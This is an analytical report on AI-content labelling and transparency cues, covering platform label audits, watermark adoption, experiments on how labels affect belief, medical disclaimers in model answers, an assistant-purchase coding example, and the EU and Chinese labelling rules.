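An automatic label usually appears only if the AI tool marks the file, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads it and displays the result. If each of these three steps worked 80% of the time, only 51% of AI-made posts would get a label. Many companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which adds to the file a signed record of the tool and any edits. A screenshot doesn't keep this record. A C2PA organiser told Indicator that some platforms read the record but don't show users the result.

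The results depended heavily on which tool had made the content. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, published by IPTC, which maintains a rival way of marking files, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

A platform's percentage therefore depends on the auditor's mix of tools. If Google, OpenAI and Meta each accounted for a third of the items, LinkedIn could have reached 67% by labelling everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Leaving out Meta's images would have raised LinkedIn's score to 100%. As with cue counts, comparing separate figures for each tool is safer. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% could also be partly due to chance, because with about 100 posts in each audit, the difference would have a standard error of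 about 7 percentage points.

Indicator posted only AI-made content, so its audits don't measure how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. A platform that labelled every picture would have scored 100%. Platforms do sometimes mislabel real photographs, and Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained about labels on their images (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*).

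### Marks inside the files

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined the first step, marking the file, in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They selected 50 widely used image generators from web searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They made at least two images with each, normally one of a PhD student and one fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They inspected the files with detection software and read the generators' documentation.

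| What they found | Generators (of 50) |
|---|---|
| A hidden, machine-readable mark | 19 |
| A hidden mark, but in only some of the images | 5 of those 19 |
| A visible mark | 9 |
| A visible mark that the user could switch off or pay to remove | 5 of those 9 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues consider only four generators (8%) adequate, those that add a visible mark and offer no option to remove it. Twelve generators put a hidden mark in the file's metadata, which is easy to delete, and only eight used an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels.

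The share of AI images that carry a mark is probably higher than 38%, because the researchers counted a small app the same as ChatGPT. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, but the marks often disappeared in apps that other developers built on those models. The count may also have missed watermarks that only their makers can detect, unless the documentation mentioned them. The study predates the European duty to mark AI content, so an unmarked image was not a violation.

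A hidden mark becomes a transparency cue only when an app displays it or gives people a way to check it. In that sense, a public detector is a traceability hook for an AI label. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. A user who checks content with a public detector could therefore get the wrong answer.

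### What AI labels do to belief

Many people want AI labels to avoid being deceived, but whether a picture is AI-made doesn't determine whether the story it accompanies is true. To find out how people use the labels, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 news-like posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the claims were true, and half of the pictures were AI-made. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI-made picture. In the third group, a third of the posts had the wrong label or were missing one.

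| Post | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made picture | More (84.9% with a label, 82.1% without) |
| True claim, AI-made picture | Fewer |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer |
| True claim, real photograph | No significant change |

People had apparently treated the label as a verdict on the claim. They doubted true stories that had one and were readier to believe false stories that didn't. The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

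d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that someone believed, F is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A person who is guessing scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Given how cautious participants were overall, these scores correspond roughly to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The labels did little harm in total, but they didn't make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

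The experiment differed from ordinary use. The researchers told participants to look for false claims, and they wrote the true captions for the AI-made pictures themselves because they found too few real examples. Still, three quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

Missing labels are likely to mislead people most on platforms that label only some AI content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. After seeing partial labelling, participants rated unlabelled content as more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

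At the rates Indicator found, the lack of a label should barely reassure anyone. If 200 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and no real photographs, then 133 of the 933 unlabeled pictures are AI-made. That is 14%, compared with 20% in the whole feed. At Instagram's March rate, the figure would be 18%.

Labels on text may affect people less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Although 95% of people in the AI group believed the label, their opinions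 moved about as far as those of people who saw none (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label is therefore unlikely to have cancelled more than a fifth of the effect.

That result might not apply to a plain "AI-generated" label, since the word "expert" could have made the AI sound more trustworthy. The researchers also removed factual errors and chose topics on which few people hold firm views, and the answers date from 2024. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults instead of an online panel. People who saw an AI label on an article considered the article less accurate, but the label had few wider effects.

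Labels can also fail to change what people already believe about an image. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults an article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many thought even the real photograph was synthetic, and labels did little to correct such mistakes. Participants who believed an image was AI-generated rated the news outlet about 10 percentage points lower, whether or not they were right. The researchers conclude that the belief caused the lower ratings, but distrust of an outlet could also make people quicker to call its photographs fake.

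### Warnings inside an answer

For AI assistants, how to measure a cue depends on whether the app's designers or the AI model produced it. Designers can put a permanent line such as "Answers may be wrong" under the text box, and a coder can record it like any other label. A warning that the model writes into its answer may change or disappear when someone asks the same question again.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured warnings of this second kind. They submitted 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

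| Models released in | Models tested on questions | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The third comes mostly from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models from 2024 averaged about 1%. The decline was therefore less smooth than it appears from the yearly averages, but disclaimers had clearly become rare, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

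Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI responses to medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. That year, Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, an average of 41%. The other three models were at or near zero, so the average for all four should be about 10%. The same calculation for 2023 gives 20%, close to the published figure. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have fallen by about half, and nearly all of those in 2025 came from Gemini.

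The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to when companies released the models. They used the models through programming interfaces, so the study would have missed any permanent warning in an app, such as one ChatGPT users may have seen in 2025. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Guo and Wei's cue types group cues with the same wording and steps, so they don't suit such warnings, each of which a model can phrase in hundreds of ways. Coders would need to group warnings by meaning and report how often each meaning appears over repeated runs. They would also have to decide what counts as a warning. Including advice to see a doctor would have raised the percentages, and that advice may be more useful to a worried patient than a reminder that the assistant is not a doctor.

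A higher percentage isn't always better either, because a warning on every answer is as uninformative as a reason that appears in every TikTok explanation. Some older models gave warnings selectively. GPT-4 Turbo from 2023 included one for 34% of all mammograms but for 52% of those in the category most suggestive of cancer. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded to suit the seriousness of the case. They also found that models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. But newer models tended to be both more accurate and less cautious, so this doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline.

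A source link under an answer is a traceability hook, but the linked page may not support the claim. An auditor would have to open a sample of links and check each against the sentence it accompanies. For example, if nine in ten answers have a link but a third of those links don't support the text, only six in ten answers give the user a sound way to check.

### Coding a purchase

Ana asks an assistant to reorder coffee for less than €15. It visits three shops, then displays a permission prompt: "Buy 500 g of decaf from this shop for €13.50?" She presses "Approve". The assistant replies that it has ordered her usual coffee from the cheapest shop. Two links appear under the reply: "See steps", which opens an activity log, and "Report a problem".

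| Attribute | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision type | None fits | The assistant bought something for her |
| Interaction depth | 0 for the prompt, 1 for the log | The prompt appears unasked, and one tap opens the log |
| Information | Reason-giving | "Usual" and "cheapest" explain the choice |
| Traceability hook | Yes | "See steps" leads to the log |
| Consequence statement | Partial | The prompt gives the shop and price, but not whether Ana can cancel or whether her approval covers later orders |
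| Contestability | Yes, on paper | "Report a problem" sends a complaint to the assistant's maker, which may not get her money back |

Traceability also works well as a measure for AI assistants. Ana can check "cheapest" against the three prices in the log, which is more than most explanations in a feed allow. But the log is useful only if software recorded each step as it happened, because a summary the model wrote afterwards is just a longer stated reason. A researcher could test this by setting up one of the shops and comparing the log with the shop's own records of which pages the assistant opened and when. Andreou and colleagues used a similar method when they compared Facebook's ad explanations with the targeting settings of their own ads.

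The word "usual" depends on a preference the assistant remembered. A memory notice would appear when the assistant stored that preference, ideally with a link to view or delete it. To test the delete button, a researcher could remove the preference, start a new conversation and order coffee again. If the assistant still chose decaf on most attempts, while a new account got ordinary coffee, the deletion probably hadn't worked. A researcher could test sponsored answers in a similar way by paying for a shop to appear, using many accounts to ask for coffee, and counting how often the shop came up without a label.

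Consequence statements matter more here than in a feed, because Ana can scroll past an unwanted video but has to return unwanted coffee. Timing also matters, but the codebook doesn't record whether a cue appears before or after the decision, so a prompt beforehand and a receipt afterward could get the same code. To cover actions, it would need to record this timing and how long the user has to undo each action. It should also distinguish a complaint form from a way to get a refund.

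Interaction depth is the hardest attribute to adapt. The log is one tap away when the reply arrives, but after ten more messages Ana has to scroll back, and a week later she has to find the right conversation first. If she gave the order by voice, there may be no screen at all. Coders could count from two fixed points, such as the moment after the purchase and the app's opening screen the next day. Fewer taps aren't always better, because the permission prompt adds one on purpose. Dong and colleagues accept this kind of extra step as legitimate, as long as people don't get so many prompts that they approve them without reading.

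An average can also hide the most serious failure. If an assistant asks permission before 99% of purchases, its score looks excellent, but one purchase in a hundred goes ahead without consent. A researcher who tried 20 purchases would have an 82% chance of missing the fault (0.99²⁰), and would need to try 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would be safer for the app's ordinary software to block every payment until the user approves. An auditor could then inspect that rule instead of estimating how often the model asks.

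### Labelling duties in the EU and China

Europe's rules for these cues are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which is separate from the Digital Services Act. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that provide AI systems must design them to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-made content. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty, which now covers them too.

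Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains that the duty to identify an AI covers agents and avatars as well as chatbots, and that companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission has also designed icons that companies may use as labels.

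Under the Act, some AI-made pictures, such as an obvious cartoon of a dragon, need only the hidden mark and no visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that when content does need a disclosure, people must get clear information by the time they first encounter it. That comes close to requiring an interaction depth of zero, so a label that appears only after someone opens a menu would probably come too late. But the duty falls on deployers, and the researchers point out that ordinary end-users have none under the Act. Someone who posts a deepfake for fun may not have to label it.

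Companies have responded to the marking duty in different ways. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic says readers won't be able to tell its watermarked text from other text, and the company plans to offer a tool for detecting the watermark. OpenAI said it was embedding "provenance signals". A student who reads a watermarked essay will see no cue unless someone runs the essay through a detector.

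China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and enforcement began that day (Caixin Global, *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse*, 2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires both perceptible labels and hidden marks, and sets out where the labels must go. A video needs one at the start and around the player, while text can have one at the beginning, middle or end, or in the surrounding interface. A mandatory technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on the same date and includes examples for interactive screens.

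Unlike Article 50, the Chinese rules give platforms explicit instructions for labeling what users upload. Platforms must label a file as AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-made if neither applies but the platform detects signs of AI. Readers thus learn something about how strong the evidence is, which they couldn't learn from a single "AI-generated" label. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove the labels.

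As an exception, an AI service may provide content without a visible label to users who ask for it, if its user agreement makes them responsible for labelling. The service must keep records for at least six months. These records could help an investigator trace an unlabelled video, but they give its viewers nothing to check.

Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so anyone can repeat their count now that Europe's marking duty applies to older generators too. A tester would still have to post the images to learn how many of those marks lead to a label in a feed.
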